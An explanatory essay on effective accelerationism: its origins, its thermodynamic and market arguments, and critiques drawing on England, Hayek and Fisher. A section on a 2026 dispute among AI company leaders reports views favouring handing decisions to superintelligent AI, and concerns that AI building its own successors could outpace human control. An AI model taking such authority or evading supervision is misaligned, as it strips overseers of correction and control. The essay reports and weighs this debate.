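# Effective accelerationism and the political role of engineers in governing AI

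## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (adherents say "ee-ack"), is a movement of technologists that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technology, and artificial intelligence above all, to advance as fast as possible, with markets and builders setting the direction and governments mostly not interfering. They tend to favour publishing AI software openly so that no one company controls it. The first half of the name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), an older movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Some of them work on reducing risks from AI. The second half comes from accelerationism, a family of theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technology to transform society.

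Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The founders of e/acc set out to oppose the worry that some company will build AGI before anyone knows how to align it, and that an existential catastrophe will follow. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the movement's best-known founder, has put the probability of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero", according to the writer Émile Torres in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023).

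### Accelerationism before e/acc

The idea behind accelerationism predates the term. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that dissolves settled customs and roles. Food, for example, stops being just what keeps a household alive and becomes a commodity that stirs up further wants. The process never finishes, because whatever capitalism frees from custom is soon turned into something for sale. One revolutionary proposal at the time was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to go further into the market's own movement instead, and they took the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche. Marx had reasoned similarly in 1848, when he supported free trade because he expected it to sharpen class conflict and bring revolution sooner.

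The British philosopher Nick Land abandoned Deleuze and Guattari's search for something emancipatory in all this. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students at the University of Warwick who mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They imagined markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, techno-capital, which people could not control and which would keep revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpassed humanity and did away with it. Mark Fisher, a member, later described the group's mood as a celebration of the irrelevance of human agency. The collective had broken up by the early 2000s. Land moved to China and has since lost much of his following by endorsing far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism, as Kevin Roose wrote in *The Automation Race* (The New York Times, 2023).

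Benjamin Noys, a British critic and opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name in a 2010 book. He used the word for the French writers of the 1970s who hoped to ride capitalism's forces until they destabilised capitalism itself. A 1967 science fiction novel had already used the word in another sense. People Noys meant to criticise then adopted the name for themselves. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) describes a few years of manifestos and counter-manifestos after 2013, which their writers fought over on blogs and Twitter, often without anyone being sure who had written what.

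### From late-night chats to Forbes

Verdon, a Canadian, studied mathematics and physics at McGill and quantum information at Waterloo. He helped to write Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers and worked at Google X, the company's experimental laboratory. During the pandemic he opened a Twitter account under the name "Beff Jezos". In an interview released in July 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, *Manifold*, he said that he had felt watched at work and chose the name so that people would think he worked at Amazon. He said he also wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. He got to know a handful of other pseudonymous users, many of them frustrated employees of large technology companies, and they talked late into the night on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat service, about where civilisation was going.

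In May 2022 four of these people, under the handles @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter announcing effective accelerationism. Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) that several readers asked what on earth it was, and that Verdon has admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from physics for the growth of intelligence and makes a case for markets over central control. Verdon recalls writing it in his last two weeks of holiday before he founded Extropic, which designs energy-saving chips for AI.

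Effective accelerationism draws less on Land than its name suggests. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mentions him once, in a footnote that credits him with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence. Its argument relies far more on the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. On Hsu's podcast, Verdon accepted Land's point about capitalism, but he also described e/acc as partly a matter of realising that you have more power to steer the world than you think, which is nearly the opposite of what Fisher remembered from Warwick.

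The early material is an unreliable guide to Verdon's own views, as he openly admits. He believed Twitter's ranking system rewarded violent agreement and violent disagreement, so he created a character who took the position furthest from the prevailing one, wherever his own opinions lay between safety and unfettered acceleration. Some of the slogans were therefore meant to provoke, but he apparently believed the physics argument, since he was still making it at length under his own name four years later.

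For some months hardly anyone outside these circles noticed. Roose first heard of e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissed it as a fringe novelty for bored tech workers. Two events gave it an audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which made AI a public matter almost immediately. Then in March 2023 effective accelerationists gained a highly visible opponent when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked laboratories to pause work on systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including some leading AI researchers.

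Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began joining the movement's voice chats and declared himself a believer. So did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom also showed support, and some new supporters added "e/acc" to their online names. In October Andreessen listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his own manifesto. In November several hundred people danced in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". The musician Grimes, who had warned the movement's founders in March that they were frightening people and inviting regulation, played a set there.

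The same month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Much of the press described this as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres, in Truthdig, thought this description too simple, since Altman had himself asked for government regulation of AGI projects.

On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos, against his wishes, as Verdon, who was then 31. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had matched Verdon's voice to Jezos's, and Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest. Later that month he gave a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman, and he has argued for e/acc under his own name ever since.

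### Opponents and neighbours

Effective accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". A doomer expects AI to end in catastrophe. "Decel" is short for decelerationist and covers anyone who wants technology to slow down; Torres suspects it is a play on "incel". Both words are insults, and accelerationists apply them loosely. Their targets include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who has called for a ban on building AGI, regulators who want audits, supporters of degrowth, and, according to Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, timid employees of big technology firms who have stopped trying to make anything new. The labels fit some critics badly. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who dismissed e/acc's founders as "absolutely bonkers", is also a critic of effective altruism. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, objects to presenting the debate as two-sided because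 this leaves out researchers who study harms that AI is already doing, such as biased algorithms and badly paid hidden labour.

The labels also make the founders sound more reckless than they have sometimes been. Bayeslord complained publicly about people who said e/acc opposed alignment work, which he regards as valuable engineering. He said he objected to letting fear guide policy and to people who wanted power.

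The most important related movement is effective altruism (EA), which differs from effective accelerationism over how dangerous AGI is. Effective altruists who work on AI think AGI could kill everyone, and many of them want governments to slow its development. Effective accelerationists think the danger is negligible and slowing down would be harmful. Torres argues that their real target is longtermism, the part of EA concerned with the far future, since many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have no strong view about AGI. Torres also thinks the two camps share a great deal, including a wish to spread civilisation through space, and would put them an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across. Verdon has conceded that they agree on quite a few things. But they disagree about whether to regulate AGI or leave it alone, which is most of what lawmakers have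 to decide.

Transhumanists want to use technology to remake human beings. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* say that e/acc, "in contrast to transhumanism", gives no special preference to living tissue as the carrier of intelligence. As Torres pointed out in Truthdig, this is wrong about transhumanists, most of whom would happily see minds running on machines. The two movements differ more clearly in how they measure success. Transhumanists start from people and ask how to improve them, while Verdon starts from civilisation's growth, which he measures in captured energy, and does not mind how much of it is human. Individuals can hold both views. When an interviewer asked whether he would upload his own mind, Verdon said "absolutely".

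The other accelerationisms are easier to tell apart from e/acc. Left accelerationists, chiefly Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in the 2010s, wanted to take over capitalism's technology, especially automation, to move beyond capitalism, whereas effective accelerationists want capitalism to continue and speed up. Militant accelerationists are far-right extremists who commit or encourage racist violence in the hope of collapsing society and founding a white state. E/acc's founders want the present civilisation to grow and would count its collapse as total failure. Noys treats both militant accelerationism and e/acc as survivals of a right-wing accelerationism that descends from Land. That is a fair account of their ancestry, at least for e/acc, but it is little help in predicting what either group will do next.

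Neoreaction is the movement most easily confused with e/acc, because both draw on Land. Its followers, who also read the blogger Mencius Moldbug, want to replace liberal democracy with a monarchy or with a state that a chief executive runs like a firm. E/acc has no settled doctrine about who should rule. The closest thing to one in its founding notes is another footnote, which welcomes the idea of many small "network states" with different forms of government competing for members and money.

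### Where the movement stands

Noys thinks the older accelerationism is close to dead. He finds that few people still claim the name, apart from far-right attackers and the effective accelerationists, whom he places in the upper levels of the corporate world. Writing in the preface to a new edition of his own book on accelerationism, he also asks whether a critic like him is helping to keep it alive.

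"We won, right?" Verdon said on Hsu's podcast in 2026. "At least for now." He meant that e/acc had created a body of opinion large enough to stop the United States from over-regulating AI, though he also thought that "maybe the pendulum's swinging back". He offered no evidence that e/acc caused the policy, and Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 presidential election is an obvious alternative explanation. After that election, Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, while Aaron Levie, who runs the software firm Box, simply spoke of cutting red tape. Noys and Verdon may both be right, if fewer people need the label once people in office support the policy.

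Verdon said he used to want pure decentralisation but now accepts that some balance with central authority is necessary. He would tolerate a few broad rules from the top, much as a central bank sets one interest rate. But he thinks every current proposal for regulating AI is misjudged in scope, and he wants no regulation at all until people understand the technology better.

The movement's politics have shifted more. In an early Twitter poll, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. In late 2023 Tan protested that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. This delighted the blogger Xenogothic, one of the older accelerationists, who wrote in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) of having thought from the start that it was a "centrist accelerationism." By 2026 Verdon described himself as aligned with the Trump administration and praised its AI policy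 as leaning libertarian. Verdon is one founder and does not speak for everyone in a movement its members call leaderless.

No one seems to know how many members e/acc has. It has no membership list or subscription, and anyone can add "e/acc" to an online profile. Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, counted "several dozen" prominent Silicon Valley figures moving towards it besides Andreessen and Tan. Studio Dirt put the following of Verdon's account at 67,100 around the time Forbes named him, a number that must include critics, journalists and people who just liked the jokes. Most of the supporters reporters could name were founders and investors. Nobody can work out from such figures how many adherents there are, let alone what share of working engineers agree with them.

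## The argument from thermodynamics and its consequences for humans

Effective accelerationists could have argued that new technology makes people richer and left it there. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* go much further and derive the case from physics. They are a string of loose bullet points, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Matter that keeps receiving energy rearranges itself so that it captures free energy (energy that can do work) and dissipates it (turns it into heat, which is much harder to use).
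2. Life began this way. Intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation, and companies, states and capitalism are larger versions.
3. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy, a measure of disorder.
4. Bigger and smarter civilisations are better at this, so the universe favours them.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along.

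The argument takes its physics mainly from Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. His work is serious, but it addresses a much narrower question than which future will happen, and the argument goes wrong in moving from one to the other. The argument also needs a reason for people to help the universe, which the physics could not provide even if it were right.

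### The Crooks relation

Imagine someone compressing a gas in a cylinder by pushing in a piston. Pushing extremely slowly takes the least possible work. Pushing faster takes more on average, and the extra ends up as heat in the surroundings. If the person then lets the piston out at the same speed, the gas gives some of the work back. The amounts differ a little from one run to the next, because the molecules move at random. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, used this example in 1999 to explain a rule that holds however violently someone moves the piston. In terms of work, the rule is:

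P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[β(W − ΔF)]

Here W is the work that one run takes. P_F(W) is the probability that the forward process, the compression, takes that much work, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse process, the expansion, gives the same amount back. ΔF is the gas's free energy at the end minus its free energy at the start, which equals the least possible work. β is 1/(k_B T), where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The notation exp[x] means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. W − ΔF is the wasted, or dissipated, work.

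If energy is measured in units of k_B T, β drops out. Suppose the least possible work is 2 units and one compression takes 5, so the person wastes 3. A compression that takes 5 units is then about 20 times (exp[3]) as likely as an expansion that returns 5. If the compression took 12 units, 10 would be wasted and the ratio would be exp[10], or about 22,000. The more energy a process wastes, the less likely it is to run backwards.

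This compares a process with its own reversal. It does not compare one future with another. Suppose a molecule in shape A can change into shape B, wasting 3 units, or into shape C, wasting 10. An equivalent rule applies to each change, and these made-up figures obey it:

| Change | Energy wasted | Chance within an hour | Chance of the reverse within an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
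| A to C | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220 million | 22,000 |

Turning into C wastes more than three times as much energy as turning into B, but the molecule is 2,000 times as likely to become B. A high energy barrier between A and C would be enough to cause this. A log can lie in a cold fireplace for years, even though burning would release a great deal of energy. Left undisturbed for long enough, the molecule would most likely end up as C, but only because it would be settling into equilibrium, and a living thing can't do that and stay alive.

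### The heat that a copy costs

England applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of a paper he published the following year, worked out the least heat that a replicator must release to make one copy. The published version has a compact form:

β Δq ≥ ln(g/δ) − Δs_int

Δq is the average heat released in making one copy, and β is the same as before. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from at rate δ. Δs_int is the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k_B, and ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. So a replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart has to release more heat.

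England applied this to a real RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. The minimum heat release came to 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the minimum for the same reaction would be 16, more than the reaction can supply. This fits an older idea that life started with RNA. England also estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times its minimum heat.

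*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederives England's relation by another route, describes the consequence more carefully: a replicator that dissipates more has the potential to grow faster. This does not mean that releasing more heat makes a thing copy itself. An electric heater releases far more heat than a bacterium but does not replicate.

Even this may be too generous. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's framework but argues that nobody can use the formula for growth and decay in the usual way. If replicators mostly vanished by falling apart spontaneously into their original ingredients, thermodynamics would require them to form mostly by spontaneous assembly too, rather than by replication. Real replicators nearly always break down into something else, and no general law connects their rate of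 breakdown to their rate of growth. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum was 7.6 units of entropy. By England's own estimate, the bacterium produces about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times that minimum, so the limit constrains very little.

### Do wasteful futures win?

The Notes have better support in a later paper of England's, which does compare two different futures. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) examined what makes a system more likely to end up in one of two conditions than the other. They found that an outcome is more likely if more arrangements of the atoms count as that outcome and if the barriers on the way are low. It is also more likely if the system releases more heat in getting there, provided that the amount of heat varies little from one attempt to the next.

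So if all else is equal, the more dissipative outcome is more likely. But other factors are rarely equal, and they can easily outweigh dissipation. Perunov and colleagues admit that calculating the barriers' effect would require knowing the rate of every possible change in the system, at which point one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They also reject the rule that the system will take whichever path releases the most heat on average.

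England has been more cautious than his admirers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England wrote that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He added that we can't generally assume dissipation will keep rising. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) describes a toy chemistry simulation by England and two colleagues in which the system absorbed a lot of energy, changed irreversibly, and ended up worse at absorbing energy than before.

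Other physicists have looked for a general law that systems far from equilibrium settle into the state that produces the most entropy. *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles* reports that one version of this law has no general proof and is wrong in many cases. Living things do not seem to follow such a law either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) examines models of molecular motors, daily body clocks and the way cells adjust to signals, and concludes that real systems appear to operate at intermediate amounts of dissipation.

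The argument gets weaker when it is applied at larger scales. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no error in England's mathematics but objects to how e/acc uses it. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does the bare soil that would be there without the tree. Lifeless Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the sun, so it takes in and gives off about as much solar energy in total as Earth does. England's theory also assumes an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source.

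Even if the universe had a goal of increasing entropy, civilisation would be an odd way to achieve it, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than stars, planets and living things. According to the essay's calculations, throwing a bacterial colony's food into an ordinary black hole would always produce more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it. If a future civilisation used all the energy of the Milky Way and then steered two black holes apart to save an inhabited system, it would prevent more entropy than it could produce in billions of years, so the rescue would be terrible by the accelerationists' own measure.

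The Notes avoid this by switching measures, from turning free energy into entropy to turning it into "utility". These two goals often conflict. Verdon's company, for example, designs energy-saving chips, which is sensible engineering but an odd way to increase entropy. He could answer that cheaper computing leads people to do so much more of it that total energy use rises. That may well be true, but it depends on how people respond to prices rather than on thermodynamics.

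A more modest version of the physics survives. One commenter on the essay points out that the balance may tip towards complex structures in many of the universe's systems, perhaps including Earth. An accelerationist could also drop thermodynamics and rely on natural selection, since things that are good at gathering resources and copying themselves tend to spread. But bacteria also thrive under natural selection, so it gives no assurance that intelligence will keep growing, and still less that a society without regulation will outlast one with it. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), even a sympathiser who accepts the will of the universe suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

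### Why help the universe?

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help the process along. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts cannot establish what people ought to do without a premise about what is good. A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but thinks it would be wrong. The doctor says the universe wills that she die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can go to younger living things. Few people regret the centuries spent overcoming what *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calls nature's "penchant for infant death".

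Accelerationists reply that people get their values from their culture, and that cultures compete, so those whose values help them grow will outlast the others. They conclude that what people think is right will converge on what selection favours. This is a reasonable guess about which values will be common, but it does not show that those values are correct, since a creed's followers could also spread it by massacring their neighbours.

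A better reply is to admit the missing premise and defend it. In the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender reports Verdon's view that a world with less consciousness has less value than one with more. This is a premise about what is good, and many people would accept some version of it. But once it is accepted, the thermodynamics adds nothing to the moral argument. The question becomes whether acceleration will produce more consciousness or a catastrophe that ends it. Effective altruists who worry about AI are asking almost exactly that question, and England's equations do not help answer it.

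It is also odd to campaign for something inevitable. The LessWrong essay on dissipative adaptation remarks that a person who falls out of an aeroplane does not have to decide whether to support gravity. If there is a strong physical tendency towards ever greater intelligence, regulators cannot stop it and e/acc has nothing to do. The campaign is needed only if regulators can stop it, which would mean that the tendency is rather weak.

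The best answer is that a tendency can exist without guaranteeing the outcome in every case. Intelligence might spread in most places where it arises, but any one civilisation could still stagnate and fail, and advocates could make success likelier or quicker in ours. The Notes seem to take this view when they warn that keeping humanity in its present state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

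I̵t is a coherent position, but it costs the movement its main reassurance.

If a civilisation can fail by being too cautious, it can presumably also fail by being careless, and the general tendency does not show which danger is greater here. Yet the Notes use the tendency to dismiss worries about "zombie" machines, meaning intelligent systems with no inner experience, on the grounds that these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. England's work does not mention consciousness. Verdon's view that the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero needs other support.

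### What happens to people

Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and does not mind what intelligence is made of. The Notes argue that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars, where most of the free energy is. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every species had feared being surpassed by its own descendants.

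That last point is true, but most of those ancestral species are extinct. "Leaving biology behind" could mean that people copy their minds into machines, that machines spread through space while people continue to live on Earth, or that machines replace people altogether. These are very different prospects for anyone alive now, and the Notes do not specify which is meant.

Verdon's defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that post-humanists would accept an AI that killed everyone. The defender says Verdon does not expect this to happen, because it would leave less consciousness in the world. But if the machines were conscious and there were trillions of them, killing eight billion people could leave more consciousness than before. A post-humanist who objects to this, as most surely would, must also believe that existing people matter for their own sake.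 Verdon sometimes talks as if he believes this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he says he wants humans to become formidable enough that neither AI nor visitors from another planet could disrupt them.

Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto describes techno-capital as perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, because the machines work for people. Verdon could agree that this is true today, but the two men differ over what would happen if machines no longer needed people. Andreessen's claim requires machines to keep serving human customers, whereas Verdon's measure of success, the growth of civilisation, could keep rising without them. Both men want fewer restrictions on AI, so they can support the same policies for now without settling this question.

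### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies, none of them speaking for e/acc, had a related argument about whether people should let superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) make important decisions for them. On 25 November Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. They think that if an AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers. This reasoning has little to do with the will of the universe.

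Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

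Rival executives had already been attacking the general idea of a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said "I want people to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. If Ball is right, some of the people whom accelerationists call doomers expect much the same future as Verdon does.

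Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026), quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. Axios stood by its report.

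He then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

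The report and the denial conflict less than their tone suggests. Axios's headline was about surrendering free will, which Amodei denied, but its story was about surrendering some decisions. The claim about opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed sources and doesn't indicate how many employees hold that view. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction between governing and doing a task works well enough for cars and cancer drugs, but not for the economy he raised only as a possibility in his 2024 essay, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

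The tasks people give to AI can also add up. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei thinks this kind of work may need limits, because AI that builds its own successors without enough supervision could improve faster than people can control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. This loss of understanding could happen even if no one decides to put an AI in charge.

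## The argument from markets against central control of AI

The case for leaving AI alone does not have to rest on physics. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also contain an argument about government, which someone could accept without believing a word about entropy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Society is so complex and chaotic that nobody can predict well what an intervention will do.
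2. Regulators work from crude models, and from information that loses accuracy on its way up to them.
3. If the people at the top of a hierarchy are corrupt, everything below them goes wrong too.
4. Markets with plenty of variety and competition find better solutions than planners do.
5. Governments should therefore let the market discover what a new technology such as AI is good for.

The founders wrote this argument in the language of control engineering. They complain that regulators rely on "low-order" models, meaning roughly that regulators consider a rule's direct effect and perhaps one round of side effects. They don't think more surveillance would help either. A government that could see everything would still have to simplify what it saw into something officials could understand, and the founders think society is too complicated for that.

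They give no examples of crude regulation, but California's SB 1047 is a good one. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the blockchain Ethereum and has his own alternative to e/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but decided in hindsight that its drafters had fitted it too closely to the technology of the day. He pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained V3, a top-quality model, for about $6 million. That figure leaves out the research before the final training run, but even a much larger one would have fallen below the bill's threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs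 from training to answering questions, so training cost was becoming a worse measure of what a model could do.

Society is hard to predict, but people can often improve a system they cannot predict. Speed limits reduce road accidents, even though nobody can forecast next month's accidents. And if society is too chaotic for a regulator to foresee the effects of a safety rule, it is also too chaotic for Verdon to foresee what would happen without one. The founders would answer that markets adapt as they go and do not need a forecast, which is a good answer as long as people can correct mistakes afterwards.

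Corruption at the top is a danger, and Buterin worries about it as much as the founders do. He thinks central authorities were a source of risk during Covid, because governments had funded research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. But companies are hierarchies too. If a country relied on one company's models for much of its work, a reckless chief executive could do as much damage as a corrupt minister.

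### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek (1945) made an earlier version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Many economists at the time believed that a planning board could run an economy efficiently if it had the right data and could solve the equations. Hayek replied that no board could ever have the data, because much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a particular ship is about to sail half empty. The people who know such things seldom write them down, and the details are lost in statistical averages.

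A planner therefore has to leave many decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot". But this person does not know what is happening elsewhere, as Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* explains. Hayek's solution was prices, which let people adjust to distant events without knowing about them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, whether the cause is a flooded mine or a new use for the metal. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) adds that, on Hayek's account, trading in markets also creates new information.

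Andreessen cites "Hayek's Knowledge Problem" in his manifesto and says all real information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. In Hayek's argument, a central planner fails for lack of data. The founders, whose *Notes* mention neither Hayek nor prices, make the stronger claim that a planner would fail even with all the data, because human beings can only understand simple models.

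The argument that planning fails because humans aren't clever enough is awkward for accelerationists, since an AI much cleverer than humans might be good at it. *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, an essay in *New Left Review*, argues along these lines that digital feedback could help the left coordinate production better than prices do. Buterin (2023) sees the same possibility and dreads it. In *My techno-optimism*, he quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which means that even a despot's officials can't watch everyone, though AI could. He notes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that a political elite of the same size could use similar technology to control a country.

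Hayek's argument works very well for decisions about how to use AI, because no ministry could work out which farms, hospitals and law firms should adopt which models. It has much less force against safety rules. An official who requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities doesn't need to know how customers will use it. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had no objection to bans on poisonous substances or limits on working hours, and he accepted that prices fail to deal with factory smoke. Prices reflect the scarcity of a material such as tin because its users have to pay for it, but factories don't have to pay for their smoke unless someone makes them.

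Acemoglu reads Hayek as calling for decentralisation in general, not just for markets instead of government planning. On that reading, Hayekians should also worry about an economy in which a few companies decide how everyone's AI behaves.

### Fisher's theorem

To show that variety is valuable, the founders cite a theorem from biology. The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, biologists usually write it as:

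Δw̄ = V_A / w̄

Here w̄ is mean fitness, the average number of surviving offspring per individual, and Δw̄ is how much natural selection raises it in one generation. V_A, the additive genetic variance in fitness, measures how widely individuals differ in fitness, counting only differences that their offspring predictably inherit.

Suppose a population has two equally large groups, one with a fitness of 1.0 and the other with a fitness of 1.2, and offspring exactly resemble their parents, so all the variance in fitness counts. The mean is 1.1 and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and the gain in mean fitness over one generation is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. A direct count gives the same answer. After one generation there are 120 of the fitter kind for every 100 of the other, and the mean has risen to about 1.109.

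If the groups instead have fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.4, the mean is still 1.1, but the variance is 0.09 and the gain is about 0.082. Tripling the gap between the groups makes the population improve nine times as fast.

The founders conclude that rules which make companies more alike will slow progress. This is reasonable as an analogy, since if everyone has to build AI in the same way, nobody finds out whether another way is better. But selection also reduces the variance it depends on. In the second example, the fitter group grows from half the population to 64% after one generation, 75% after two and more than 99% after ten, when hardly any variance is left and improvement has almost stopped. Mutation supplies new variety in nature, but in a market new companies have to supply it, and a dominant company may be able to buy them or keep them out. Anyone who uses the theorem to guide policy therefore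 has as good a reason to break up monopolies as to oppose regulation.

The theorem also covers only the direct effect of selection and assumes that the environment stays the same. In a forest, each tree gets more light by outgrowing its neighbours, but once they have all grown, none gets much more light than before and all have grown a lot of extra wood. Fisher knew this, and thought that a worsening environment usually cancels most of the gain from selection.

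Fitness is also different from welfare. A flu virus, for example, can be extremely fit. The nearest equivalent for a company is growth, and "mean fitness" would rise whether a company grew because its AI was better, because it skipped safety tests, or because its chatbot kept lonely people talking all night.

### Accidents and races

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the main difference between the movement and its opponents is whether they believe in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". The idea is that nobody wants to buy an AI that ignores instructions, so companies that sell one will lose customers to companies that don't. Competition probably works for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but it works badly when the damage falls on somebody else.

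Suppose two companies are about to release rival models. Safety tests cost a company 1 unit of money and cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would cost the company 100. If only one company tests, the other releases its model first and takes 9 units of business from it. Each company can then expect:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | −2 | −11 |
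| Company skips the tests | +6 | −3 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them and lose 3, when they would have lost only 2 if both had tested. If the public also loses 10,000 in an accident, skipping the tests adds 400 to its average loss. A law requiring both companies to test would benefit them as well as the public.

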